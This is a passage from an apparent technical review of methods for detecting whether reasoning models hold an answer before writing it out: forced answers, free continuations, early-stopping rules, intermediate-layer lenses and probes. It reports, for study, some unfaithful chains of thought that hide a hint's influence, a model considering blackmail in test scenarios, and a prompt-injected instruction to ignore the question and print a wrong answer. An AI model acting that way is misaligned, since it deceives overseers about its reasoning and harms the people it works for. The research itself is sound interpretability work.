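That rule does not hold for forced answers, which improved steadily. In a finer test on 50 problems, with only 2% of the chain in place, free continuations were right 90% of the time and forced answers 32%. That 2% is about 60 tokens, hardly enough to restate the question. By the halfway mark, forced answers were right 91% of the time and free continuations 88%. The fresh-computation reading predicts this pattern for a calculation under way.

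The researchers also compared continuing from a prefix with starting from scratch. On MATH-500 problems that Qwen3-32B could solve, a majority vote over eight attempts from scratch was right 87.6% of the time. Continuations were right 89.0% of the time on average when they started 10% of the way through the chain, and 94.0% when they started halfway through.

The paper's results for GPQA Diamond conflict. In the main text, the vote from scratch scores 14 to 20 points below the paper's own early-stopping method, which relies on prefixes, while in one appendix the gap is 20 to 37 points. In another appendix, which compares the same solvable problems with and without a prefix, the first 10% of the chain adds only 0.2 to 3.4 points. The widest gaps look doubtful. For Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, they depend on a score of 53% for the vote, but a single attempt by the same model scored 81%, and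 a vote over eight attempts should not do so much worse than one. A longer prefix did help on these harder questions, adding 5 to 9 points when it covered half the chain.

Damaging a short prefix also had little effect. When the researchers replaced 30% of the tokens in a 10% prefix with random ones, the success of free continuations fell by less than three points. They conclude that the answer is "deeply embedded" in the model's state. A simpler explanation is that the model still had the question and could start again. The same damage to a prefix of half the chain lowered success by nine points, presumably because the model had more written work to lose.

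Repeated wrong answers are a better sign of a stored answer. Qwen3-32B failed 17 of the 100 problems in the check. On those 17, continuations from the 10% mark agreed with each other 67% of the time, compared with 99% on the problems it could solve. By the halfway mark, agreement on the failed problems rose to 87%. The rise suggests that at least some of these errors developed as the model wrote, though 17 problems are too few to say how many.

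The models may still have had a stored answer. But free continuation measures whether a model can solve the problem from a given point, so a model with no stored answer would score just as high.

### Following free continuations through a chain

*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) samples free continuations throughout the chain, 16 from the question alone and another 16 after every 16 tokens of reasoning. This gives a sequence of distributions p₀, p₁, …, p_K, each estimating which final answers the model is likely to reach from that point.

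They measure movement by the total variation distance between consecutive distributions and add these distances up to get a path length, V. The ratio d_TV(p₀, p_K) / V shows how direct the path was. Suppose there are only two possible answers. If the probability of one goes from 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.2, each step has length 0.3, V is 0.6 and the ratio is 1. If it goes from 0.8 to 0.2 and back to 0.8, V is 1.2 and the ratio is 0. Entropy, which many earlier studies tracked, would be the same at all three points of the second path, because a split of 0.8 to 0.2 has the same entropy whichever answer leads.

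Sixteen samples give a rough estimate. If two answers each have a probability of 0.5 and those probabilities don't change, two successive estimates will still differ by about 0.14 on average by chance. Over dozens of checkpoints, this noise adds to the path length and makes direct paths look winding.

The researchers also sort chains by what happens to the correct answer. In a "rescue", it does not lead at the start but leads at the end, and the model answers correctly. In a "detour", it leads at the start and end but loses the lead in between. In an "escape", it leads at the start but the chain ends in a wrong answer. An escape does not necessarily mean that the model held the right belief and then dropped it. If most runs on a question end correctly, the correct answer leads at the start by definition, so any run that ends in a wrong answer counts as an escape, even if the model never represented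 the right answer during that run.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested sixteen open-weight models on mathematics and science questions, with reasoning chains of up to 600 tokens. They measured the point in each chain after which a single answer keeps at least 80% of the probability. This point varied more among chains by the same model on the same task (a standard deviation of 0.32 of the chain's length) than it did between models (0.16). Saying that a given model "decides early" would therefore be inaccurate for many of its chains. Only one of the sixteen models was trained specifically for long reasoning, so the figures may not apply to current reasoning models.

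*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) uses resampling to find where the outcome changes. At each token position, it substitutes alternatives the model might have written, samples completions from each, and weights the outcomes by the model's own probabilities. A "forking token" is one whose replacement leads to a very different outcome. If the outcome distribution changes sharply at a token, the choice of that token influenced the answer, which is hard to reconcile with the answer already being fixed.

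In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied how a hint influences an answer when the model never mentions it. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favours it. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first sentence of each chain, then the first two, and so on, into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations from each starting point.

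The share of continuations that ended in the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no jump at any one sentence. The text must have carried this influence, because the new prompt contained no hint and the model computed its cache afresh. Under the hint, the model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often, so it may have reconsidered less. In the original runs, the model might still have settled on the hinted answer immediately and then written towards it. The experiment can't rule this out, because it removes any such internal state. It does show that the written steps themselves influenced the answer, even in chains that most researchers would call unfaithful.

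The same study gives a reason to distrust text that the researcher supplies. In scenarios where a model considers blackmail, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences of doubt or ethical concern into its reasoning. Sentences written by hand or taken from other reasoning chains had almost no effect. The researchers also sampled from the model at the same point until it produced a sentence with a similar meaning. These sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Models seem to ignore or overwrite text that doesn't fit. An answer cue is also text that the model would not have written there, but the model has to answer immediately, with no chance to recover, so any disturbance directly affects the answer.

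### Rules for stopping early

Long chains of reasoning are slow and expensive, so much of the work on forced answers comes from engineers who want to cut them short. The crudest method is to stop at a fixed point. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) took MATH-500 problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had solved and made it answer from part of its reasoning. It still got over 90% of them right with three-quarters of the chain, about 75% with half, and nearly 50% with a quarter. They infer that models gather most of what they need early on. But the model needed the second half of the chain for about a quarter of the problems.

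Stopping as soon as the model can produce any forced answer is much worse. In *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, this rule cut the accuracy of Qwen3-32B in thinking mode from 82% to 34%, and accuracy fell by 41 to 62 percentage points across the four Qwen configurations.

A method called DEER does far better with forced answers. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, describe it in these steps:

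1. The model reasons normally until it is about to write "Wait", which often marks the start of a new line of thought.
2. The software puts an answer cue in place of "Wait", and the model writes a trial answer.
3. The software takes the highest next-token probability at each token of the trial answer and averages these values. This average is the confidence C.
4. If C exceeds a threshold, typically about 0.95, the software closes the thinking block and the model writes its conclusion. Otherwise it discards the trial answer and the reasoning resumes where it left off.

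Suppose the trial answer is 408, one digit per token, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.99 and 0.98. Their average, C, is 0.89, so the model keeps reasoning. If the first digit's probability later reaches 0.97, C rises to 0.98 and the reasoning stops. In a long answer, averaging can mask an uncertain token. One token at 0.60 followed by nine at 1.00 gives a C of 0.96, which is high enough to stop the reasoning. Yang and colleagues noticed this problem with computer code, where many tokens are predictable boilerplate.

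In its first tests, on four sizes of distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, DEER shortened the output by 31% to 43% on average and raised accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points. The conference version of *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy gains of 0.3% to 5.0% across eleven models. Some of the gain may come from stopping models that are stuck in a loop. In one of the paper's examples, the full run reached the right answer, tried a second approach that gave a different one, and then kept checking without ever giving a final answer.

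Other groups found small losses. In *When Is Thinking Enough?*, Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested DEER on three Qwen3 models and found that average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.6 points. These losses are much smaller than the collapse caused by accepting the first forced answer.

The main reason for the difference is that DEER discards most bad forced answers. If a premature "340" has a low probability, the model drops it and resumes its earlier reasoning. DEER also forces answers at favourable points, where the model is about to write "Wait" or a similar word. Xiang and colleagues found that such words often came right after the earliest point in a chain at which the model could already answer correctly. But models tend to write "Wait" just after they reach a result, so a confident trial answer of 408 may only be copied from a preceding line such as "340 + 68 = 408".

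The model may also finish its reasoning in the answer section, after the software has ended the thinking section. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that models sometimes keep reasoning there, writing "Wait" as they do so, and then produce a second end-of-thinking marker. After a DEER stop, this happened in 16% of cases for a 14-billion-parameter distilled model and 34% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, but in only 1% to 2% for two others. It never happened when a model ended its reasoning unprompted. It was most common when the stop had removed nearly all of the reasoning, and the extra text tended to be longer when the stop had removed more.

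To test whether this extra reasoning mattered, the researchers made the later tokens attend more strongly to the marker the software had inserted. On the 99 MATH-500 problems where the 14-billion-parameter model had kept reasoning, this stopped most of the extra reasoning, and accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%. So about twelve of the apparent successes of early stopping had depended on reasoning done after the stop. On the other 401 problems, accuracy rose by three points.

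Averages for the same model over five benchmarks help to separate these explanations.

| How the reasoning ended | Reasoning tokens | Tokens after the marker | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped altogether | 0 | 1,004 | 57.7% |
| DEER stop | 3,262 | 1,252 | 73.3% |
| DEER stop, then an opening answer box | 3,262 | 136 | 74.2% |
| Natural end | 4,156 | 547 | 76.9% |

With an ordinary DEER stop, the longer answer section offset most of the saving, so the total fell only from 4,703 tokens to 4,514. When Koh and colleagues added an opening answer box, the model had little room to continue reasoning, yet its accuracy did not fall. So at the points DEER selects, the answer is usually available within a few tokens, and later reasoning corrects it in only a minority of cases. Most of DEER's success comes from its choice of stopping point.

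Models can still reason when an experiment skips the thinking block, so the result may not be an answer without reasoning. The model in the table's first row still wrote about a thousand tokens. QwQ-32B wrote 4,794, almost as many as in its normal reasoning, and scored 79.7%, compared with 83.1% with normal reasoning.

A model can be highly confident in the few tokens of a trial answer it gives after a cue and still reach a different answer if allowed to keep reasoning. For Qwen3 models, DEER therefore doesn't rely only on confidence and also requires the model to produce the end-of-thinking marker itself after the trial answer. When Xiang and colleagues removed this requirement and used confidence alone, accuracy on MATH-500 was the lowest of the versions they compared. Using the marker alone worked better.

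A successful stop shows that the model could produce the right answer from that prefix without the rest of the chain. It doesn't show that the model had the answer before it wrote the preceding steps, since DEER usually keeps most of the chain. It also doesn't show how the model produced the answer after the cue. Even when average accuracy is good, the later text can change the answer in individual runs, because the model sometimes corrects a mistake there and sometimes makes one.

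Stopping rules need not force an answer. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* proposes one that samples eight free continuations and stops the main chain if enough of them succeed. It reports that this avoids 70% to 78% of the main chain, but that figure leaves out the continuations. Each runs about as long as the reasoning it replaces, so the method in effect finishes the problem eight times in parallel. The method also judges success by comparing the continuations with the correct answer, which a system in use would not have, so the reported accuracy gains of 1 to 5 points may be too high. Some other rules use a classifier trained on the model's activations.

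Xiang and colleagues have the model grade its own reasoning. Whenever a word such as "Wait" appears, they put the question and the reasoning so far into a separate prompt and ask for a score from 0 to 100 for whether the reasoning is sufficient. They stop the reasoning only if the score is 100. With Qwen3-14B, this shortened the output by 35%, and average accuracy was slightly higher (84.8% compared with 84.4%). Asking for the score in the middle of the reasoning worked less well. On MATH-500, the model then wrote 3,254 tokens, compared with 2,247 when the prompt was separate, and was slightly less accurate. With the separate prompt, the model judges the reasoning as finished text, in a new context without the original run's cache.

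## Reading predictions from a model's intermediate layers

A lens converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into probabilities for the tokens in the vocabulary. It works on what the model has already computed, whereas forced answers and free continuations make the model write more text. A researcher can apply a lens at the end of a prefix without adding an answer cue, so a cue can't have triggered the result. However, different lenses extract different information from the same vector, and the most common ones mainly show the model's next word, which in the middle of reasoning is rarely its answer.

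### The logit lens

The logit lens dates from 2020, when a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist tried it on GPT-2. It relies on the fact that each layer adds its result to the residual stream instead of replacing what is there. If hₖ is the vector that enters layer k, and Fₖ is what the layer adds, then

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + Fₖ.

After the last layer, m, the model rescales the vector (a step written here as "norm") and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W, which gives each token its score. The model's real prediction is therefore

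softmax(W · norm(hₖ + Fₖ + Fₖ₊₁ + … + Fₘ)).

The logit lens leaves out everything the remaining layers would add:

LogitLens(hₖ) = softmax(W · norm(hₖ)).

After the last layer, the lens omits nothing, so it gives the model's actual next-token prediction. On GPT-2, the lens's predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final one from layer to layer, so it was natural to think of the model as refining a guess.

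Later models fitted this picture less well. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top prediction was often the token the model had just read. On the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, the lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. These models' middle layers may still represent information about the next token in a form that the output step can't read, so the failures don't show that the models start predicting unusually late.

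The lens is also biased, even where its output looks sensible. Over a large body of text, an unbiased lens would give each token the same average probability as the model's own output does. Belrose and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log₂(p/q), where p is a token's average probability in the model's output and q is its average in the lens's output. A value of 0 means the two agree exactly. For GPT-Neo, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, differed by 0.0068 bits.

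Belrose and colleagues conclude that we can't treat the logit lens's readings across the layers as a belief changing in response to evidence. A rational agent's beliefs shouldn't move in a direction that an observer can predict in advance, because the agent could have made the change already. The logit lens's readings do move predictably, since it consistently gives the same tokens too little probability until the last layers correct this.

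### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected these faults by adding a trained adjustment at each layer:

TunedLens(hₖ) = LogitLens(Aₖhₖ + bₖ).

The vector bₖ makes up for the average contribution of the layers that the lens skips, and the matrix Aₖ corrects for changes in how the model represents features from one layer to the next. Training adjusts only Aₖ and bₖ, to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. Belrose and colleagues argue that, because the target is the model's own output, whether right or wrong, training does not reward the lens for learning anything the model has not learned. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had far less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better throughout. It also worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

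A toy example shows how the logit lens and the tuned lens can make different predictions from the same vector. Suppose a model has only three tokens, "So", "340" and "408", and a residual stream of three numbers that serve directly as their scores, with no rescaling step. The text contains "17 × 20 = 340" and an answer cue, and halfway through the layers the vector at the last position is (1, 2, 0). The logit lens therefore predicts 340. But suppose that in such places the later layers nearly always turn a state that favours 340 into an output of 408. The tuned lens can learn this regularity. Its matrix might leave the score for "So" alone, remove the score for 340, and add twice that score to 408. With b set to zero, the adjusted vector is (1, 0, 4), so the tuned lens predicts 408.

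| Token | Logit lens: score | Logit lens: probability | Tuned lens: score | Tuned lens: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 340 | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 408 | 0 | 0.09 | 4 | 0.94 |

The tuned lens correctly predicts that the model will print 408, but the model has not yet added 340 and 68 at this layer. The lens outputs 408 only because it has learned what usually comes next. A real tuned lens must use one matrix for all text at a given layer, so it could not do arithmetic in general, but it can use simpler patterns in the same way. The *Tuned Lens* software documentation describes the output as "the best prediction that can be made" from the intermediate representations, which the model itself may not have made yet.

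Belrose and colleagues tested whether the lens relies on features that the model also uses. They searched for the directions in the residual stream whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed each one from the model by setting it to its average value. At layer 18 of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a direction's effect on the lens's output had a rank correlation of 0.89 with its effect on the model's output. They found no direction that affected the lens but not the model. In another test on a smaller Pythia model, they replaced the ten most influential directions with values from unrelated text. The lens's prediction and the model's output tended to change in similar ways, especially in later layers. The match was somewhat closer for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

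This is good evidence that the tuned lens reads information the model later uses, but it doesn't establish that the model has already computed the answer the lens displays. In the toy example, removing the 340 component would lower the probability of 408 in both the lens's prediction and the model's output, so the lens would pass the test even though no layer had yet computed 408.

### The next word and the eventual answer

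Both lenses predict only the token that comes right after a given position. Suppose a prefix ends with "17 × 20 = 340". The next token is probably a line break or a word such as "and", and the lens will show this in the last layers. If the model has already worked out 408 but won't write it for another 300 tokens, there is no reason for 408 to rank highly. A low rank for 408 in the middle of reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the model has no answer. A high rank is also ambiguous, because the model may be about to write 408 as a candidate to check or as part of the next step of its working.

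In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) collected six sets of prompts that require a model to work out a known concept found in neither the prompt nor the predicted next token. They then checked whether each lens ranked that concept near the top at any layer. On two of the sets, where the next token was only a full stop or a line break, the tuned lens recovered almost none of the concepts.

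The tuned lens also tended to skip intermediate steps. To answer one prompt with "red", the model first had to identify the planet Mars. The tuned lens showed "red" at every layer from 38% of the way through the model onward. The logit lens showed meaningless fragments until the upper layers, where it showed "Mars" and then "red". Someone using only the tuned lens might conclude that the model had its answer well before it identified the planet. In roughly the first third of the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant b. Since b is the same for every input, its contribution there carries no information about the particular question.

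The logit lens did better than the tuned lens at finding these unspoken concepts, so in some layers it can show more than the next word. It is most limited to the next word at the end of the network and less so in the middle, where the readings are also less reliable.

If a researcher adds an answer cue and applies the lens after it, the lens shows the model's prediction of the answer, because the answer is now the next token. But the cue may have triggered the computation that the lens detects, which is the problem lenses seemed to avoid.

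### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues designed their own lens, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, to find concepts that a model is in a position to put into words, either immediately or later. It starts from the question of how a small change to the residual stream at one position and layer would alter the final-layer vectors at that position and all later ones. The Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives, gives the answer for one prompt. The researchers averaged it over starting positions t, positions u from t onwards, and a thousand prompts:

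Jₖ = average of ∂h(final layer, position u) / ∂h(layer k, position t), for u ≥ t.

The lens then reads a vector as

JLens(hₖ) = softmax(W · norm(Jₖhₖ)).

The logit lens is the special case of the J-lens in which Jₖ is the identity matrix, which leaves the vector unchanged. The tuned lens also applies a matrix, but that matrix is trained to match the model's output, whereas the J-lens calculates its matrix from the effects of changes to the vector. Anthropic says the aim is to find what the model "could talk about, if asked". Researchers want something similar from a forced answer, but the J-lens adds no request to the text.

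The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token through most of the network but the best at recovering unspoken concepts, on all six sets of prompts. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it works best between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. Its readings are noisy before that range and approach the model's output after it.

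In one demonstration, the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the lens partway through "crookedly". Successive layers showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven", and the final layers showed "edly", the rest of the word being copied. A model can therefore represent an answer that it isn't about to write, as the stored-estimate reading requires. But this model was instructed to do so, so the demonstration doesn't show how often models do it during ordinary reasoning.

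Another example shows an answer forming after a request. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and read the lens at the last position. The first intermediate value, 21, reached the top of the ranking about 71% of the way through the layers. The next, 42, followed about 8% later, and the answer, 49, ranked first only in the final layers. The equals sign works like an answer cue here, and the order of the values fits fresh computation. The model could hardly have computed the answer earlier, since it read the 7 immediately before the equals sign. The same measurement would be more informative after a long prefix. If 408 rose to the top without 340 or 68 appearing first, that would suggest retrieval but not prove it, because the model could also compute a product in a way the lens doesn't detect.

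To test whether the model used what the lens found, the researchers swapped one concept's component in the residual stream for another's. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", they replaced "spider" with "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, with a gap of about 17% of the network's depth. This makes it unlikely that the "spider" component worked only because it already contained the answer.

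An experiment on line lengths complicates the choice between stored estimates and fresh computation. The model was given passages with lines of roughly equal width. When it continued a passage, it broke lines at about the right column, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When it was asked to report the line length of one such passage, numbers appeared at twenty positions and it answered 46. The researchers then swapped every count in the forties with the corresponding count in the sixties. The reported length became 65, but the same swap did not change where the model broke lines. The model seems to have used information about length in both tasks, but put it into a reportable form only when the task called for a number. Similarly, a model forced to answer early may already hold and use the information it needs for the answer, but put the answer into a reportable form only when the cue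 arrives.

The J-lens assigns one direction to each token, so it can't directly show an answer that takes several tokens, as 408 does in Qwen models. The researchers built extensions for longer words, but the main one sometimes predicted the answer prematurely in early layers, much as the tuned lens does. The J-lens also ranks concepts without showing how they relate to one another. If it shows 340, 68 and 408, we can't tell which number the model represents as the product. Some readings also make no sense to humans.

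Averaging causes a further problem, which Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, analyse. An average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them. Take a direction that raises the score of 408 by 2 in one context and lowers it by 2 in another. Its average effect is zero, so the lens misses it, although it matters in both cases. For a direction v of length 1, they show that the strength of the lens's response is a product:

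‖Jv‖ = a(v) · ρ_lag(v) · ρ_context(v).

Here, a is the average size of the effect that a change along v has on the final layer, ρ_lag measures how constant the effect is from one later token to the next, and ρ_context measures how similar it is across contexts. Both ρ values lie between 0 and 1. The lens therefore gives higher scores to content with a large, steady and general effect, such as the topic of a document. A partial sum that the model needs for only a few tokens could score poorly, as could a final answer that has no effect until a single point far ahead. The standard lens uses sequences of 128 tokens, so its average excludes effects at longer distances, even though reasoning often runs to thousands of tokens.

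*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, calls the evidence compelling and predicts that the J-lens will be "useful (but limited)" in practice, for example in generating hypotheses about odd behaviour. Generating hypotheses seems the right use for it here too. A J-lens reading of 408 before any cue would be a good reason to suspect a stored answer, and a swap could then test whether the model uses it. A blank reading would be much weaker evidence that no answer is stored.

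### Exits by layer and answers that later layers overwrite

Engineers use intermediate predictions to save computation. Unlike DEER, discussed in the previous section, which shortens the written reasoning, some methods shorten a single forward pass. CALM (2022) lets a model skip its remaining layers for a token once an intermediate prediction looks reliable enough. LayerSkip (2024) trains a model to draft tokens using only its early layers and then uses the remaining layers to check and correct them. Both rely on the observation that easy tokens need fewer layers than hard ones.

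Early-exit models such as CALM are trained to produce usable predictions at intermediate layers. When CALM stops at a layer, it outputs that layer's prediction. A lens applied to an ordinary model reads a prediction from a layer that wasn't trained to produce one, and only the researcher sees it. The success of early exits therefore shows that a model can learn to settle on a token early, but not that ordinary models do. Belrose and colleagues point out that methods which alter training can't be used to analyse an existing model.

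"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also measures the "prediction depth" of an unmodified model, which is the layer after which the tuned lens's top choice stops changing. This resembles the last switch in an answer trajectory, but it counts layers within one pass instead of sentences. The paper compares prediction depth with the point in training at which a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model settled on its answer to the same question. Questions settled later in training tended to need more layers, and the correlation was positive on all eleven tasks reported, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. Prediction depth thus partly reflects how hard the question is. But it concerns a single token, and a model can settle on many next words in early layers before it has an answer to the whole question.

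Intermediate predictions are sometimes better than the final one. In 2019, Kaya and colleagues attached classifiers to the inner layers of image-recognition networks and found that for about half of the images a network got wrong, an earlier classifier had given the right label. They called this overthinking. Some of these cases must be luck, because when several classifiers make different mistakes, one will often be right by chance.

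Halawi and colleagues reported something similar in language models in 2023. When prompts included worked examples with wrong labels, the logit lens often found better answers in the middle layers than the model gave at the end. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on three models where the logit lens does not work. After misleading examples, accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another peaked at roughly 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to chance by the last.

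This could mean that the model reached the right answer and then suppressed it. A forced answer would then miss it, because forced answers come only from the last layer. But the model's task is to continue the text, and after a run of wrong labels, another wrong label is a reasonable continuation. The early layers may work out how the two sentences are related before later layers take account of the pattern in the examples. In that case, the lens would be turning an intermediate result into a label, and the model would have had no settled answer to suppress. The 2026 work on the J-lens supports this caution. It found that the last layers normally replace intermediate content with the next word, so we would expect the middle and final layers to differ even when nothing has gone wrong.

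The sequence of predictions across layers can contain information about how a model reached its answer that the output lacks. Belrose and colleagues added an instruction to prompts telling the model to ignore the question and print a wrong answer, then used the tuned lens to record the probability of each option at every layer. Using only these probabilities, standard outlier-detection methods distinguished the tampered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. In principle, the same approach might distinguish retrieved answers from newly computed ones, but researchers would need examples where they already knew which kind each answer was.

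### A lens applied throughout written reasoning

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the largest attempt to study early answers with a lens. They tested nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven reasoning benchmarks. After each step of the written reasoning, they used the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer's token. If it was above 0.3, they counted the model as committed to that answer. They also checked whether the correct answer had already appeared in the text. They counted a step as aligned if both checks gave the same result.

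On average, 61.9% of steps were aligned. The researchers sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types, and 58.0% of the 168,302 detections were "confabulated steps". They describe these as steps written after the model has settled on its answer, and conclude that the typical model resolves the answer internally and then keeps writing plausible reasoning. That would strongly support stored estimates, but a step can receive this label even if the model hasn't settled on an answer.

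By the definition in the appendix, a step is confabulated if it is a mismatch and the answer's probability changed by less than 0.02 from the neighbouring step. There is no minimum probability. A mismatch can occur because the lens shows the answer before the text does, or because the text has given the answer and the lens reads below 0.3. In the second case, a probability that stays close to zero earns the label. An invented run on 17 × 24 shows how easily this could happen:

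| Text of the step | Has 408 appeared in the text? | Lens probability of 408 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 20 = 340 | No | 0.00 | Aligned |
| 17 × 4 = 68 | No | 0.00 | Aligned |
| 340 + 68 = 408 | Yes | 0.00 | Mismatch, confabulated |
| Check: 408 ÷ 24 = 17 | Yes | 0.01 | Mismatch, confabulated |

At the end of each step, the next token is a line break or the start of a new sentence, so the lens gives 408 almost no probability. Alignment is 50%. Both mismatches count as confabulated, even though the lens never detected an early answer and the model was still working when it wrote the sum.

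One of the paper's examples follows this pattern. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model derived a minimum value of 16 and wrote the number at the end of its second step. The lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00 at that step and 1.00 at the third, where the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16". Li and colleagues accept that in such derivations the lens may track the answer's token rather than knowledge of the solution. Under their rules, the second step was a mismatch, and it would also count as confabulated if the reading before it was near zero.

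Other results in the appendices suggest that these cases are common. An estimated 85.4% of confabulated steps came from runs in which the lens did not lead the text by two or more steps. Li and colleagues take this to show that confabulation is separate from early commitment. But if the lens led by at most one step, a run could contain few steps where the model had committed to an answer that the text had not yet given. Many of the mismatches were therefore probably steps where the lens lagged behind the text, though some may come from runs in which the correct answer never appeared. On MMLU-Pro, where the lens typically crossed the threshold after the text had given the answer, 99.4% of confabulated steps came from runs without a two-step lead.

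Gemma 3 27B's output step compresses the scores, which left three of the other detectors with too little variation to register anything. All 5,880 of the model's mismatches were classified as confabulated. Li and colleagues treat this as a quirk of one model and note that the overall confabulated share is still 56.5% without it. That is a fair point about the average, but the Gemma result also confirms that a lens with a weak signal produces this label by default.

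The researchers checked whether the committed answer stayed the same during confabulated steps. In the 1,704 steps they examined, the correct answer's probability averaged 0.85 and never fell below the threshold, so the lens does seem to have detected an answer in these cases. But they make up less than 2% of the confabulated steps and don't seem typical. They came from 314 runs, or more than five per run, and the lens must have been ahead of the text at each step, because the step would otherwise have been aligned. Most such runs should therefore show a lead of two steps or more, unless the answer never appeared in the text. In the full data, however, most confabulated steps came from runs with no such lead. The researchers also selected these steps for their small changes in probability, so it is unsurprising that the answer stayed stable.

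The separate category for a lead of at least two steps gives a better estimate of early commitment. In an audit of 12,004 runs, that detector found a clear case in 2,123, or about 18%. Even this figure depends on what a high reading means. In one example, a 14-billion-parameter model gave "Evelyn" a probability of 0.97 from the first step, then spent ten steps calculating the speeds of five runners before naming Evelyn as the fastest. At the last layer, 0.97 would mean that the model was about to write "Evelyn" at the end of every step, which it plainly was not. The reading must therefore have come from an earlier layer or from some combination of layers. Li and colleagues read every second layer but don't say how they reduced these readings to one probability per step.

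Li and colleagues' other checks on the lens don't remove the difficulty. A tuned lens agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2% of steps, but both are designed to read out the next token, so they can miss the same stored answer. Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into another prompt and has the model interpret it, found the answer in about a quarter of the steps where the logit lens did not. Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is conservative. That is true of finding answers, but once the text has given the answer, each one the lens misses adds a mismatch. They describe their alignment scores as lower bounds.

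They also report that average alignment changed by less than 0.003 as they moved the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5. This suggests that few readings fall between those values, as we would expect if the lens gives values near 1 when the model is about to write the answer and near 0 otherwise. Average alignment for eight of the models is about 0.56 in this check but 0.63 in the main results, so the two analyses may not have used the same data.

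To test whether the lens had found something the model uses, the researchers altered the component of the residual stream that points towards the answer's token. With d as a direction of length 1 and α as the strength, the new vector is

h′ = h − α(h · d)d.

At α = 1, this removes the component. At α = 10, it reverses the component and makes it nine times as large. The researchers tried strengths of 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported the one that changed the answer's probability most, which they acknowledge may overstate the effect. In the biggest result, 11 of 20 answers (55%) switched between right and wrong. At the higher strengths, some outputs became repeated fragments of the answer word, and others misspelled it. Such outputs will be marked wrong whether or not the model had stored the answer earlier. The paper also gives no comparison with an equally strong change in an unrelated direction.

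The best evidence that some of this reasoning was unnecessary comes from replacing or cutting steps. Li and colleagues replaced a confabulated step with one from another question and then asked for the answer. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, compared with about 2 points when they replaced other steps in the same run. They also cut the reasoning at the confabulated step with the highest lens probability and forced an answer there. These answers were 2.8 points more accurate than ones forced a step or two away. The gain was about 8 points on two logic puzzles with simple answers, but zero on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. The model evidently didn't need some steps on the easier tasks. However, the text may already have contained the answer by those points, in which case the model only had to copy it.

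The evidence conflicts most clearly on ProsQA, a planning task in which the model traces a path through a chain of made-up categories. Li and colleagues present it as the best case of a model resolving the answer long before writing it. In one 32-billion-parameter model, the lens probability of the answer was above 0.8 from the first step, and the model wrote more than 30 further steps. Yet when the researchers asked models for the answer without any reasoning, accuracy was close to zero, compared with over 94% with reasoning. If the models had resolved the answer while reading the question, they should have been able to give it when asked. They may have needed the first written step to find the answer, or the lens may have been picking up a name already prominent in the question.

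## Classifiers trained on activations during reasoning

A lens mostly shows the token a model is about to write. Researchers can instead train a classifier, or probe, on the model's activations to predict any target they choose, including an answer that may be thousands of tokens away. Like a lens, a probe adds no cue to the text. If it can predict the final answer from a prefix, information about that answer must have been in the activations before anyone asked for it. But this doesn't show that the model had already worked out the answer, because the probe may have computed it from other information in the activations.

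### How a probe predicts the final answer

Researchers first let the model finish its reasoning on a large set of questions, and they save the activations at each token and the answer at the end. The simplest probe is linear. It takes the vector h from one position and one layer and computes

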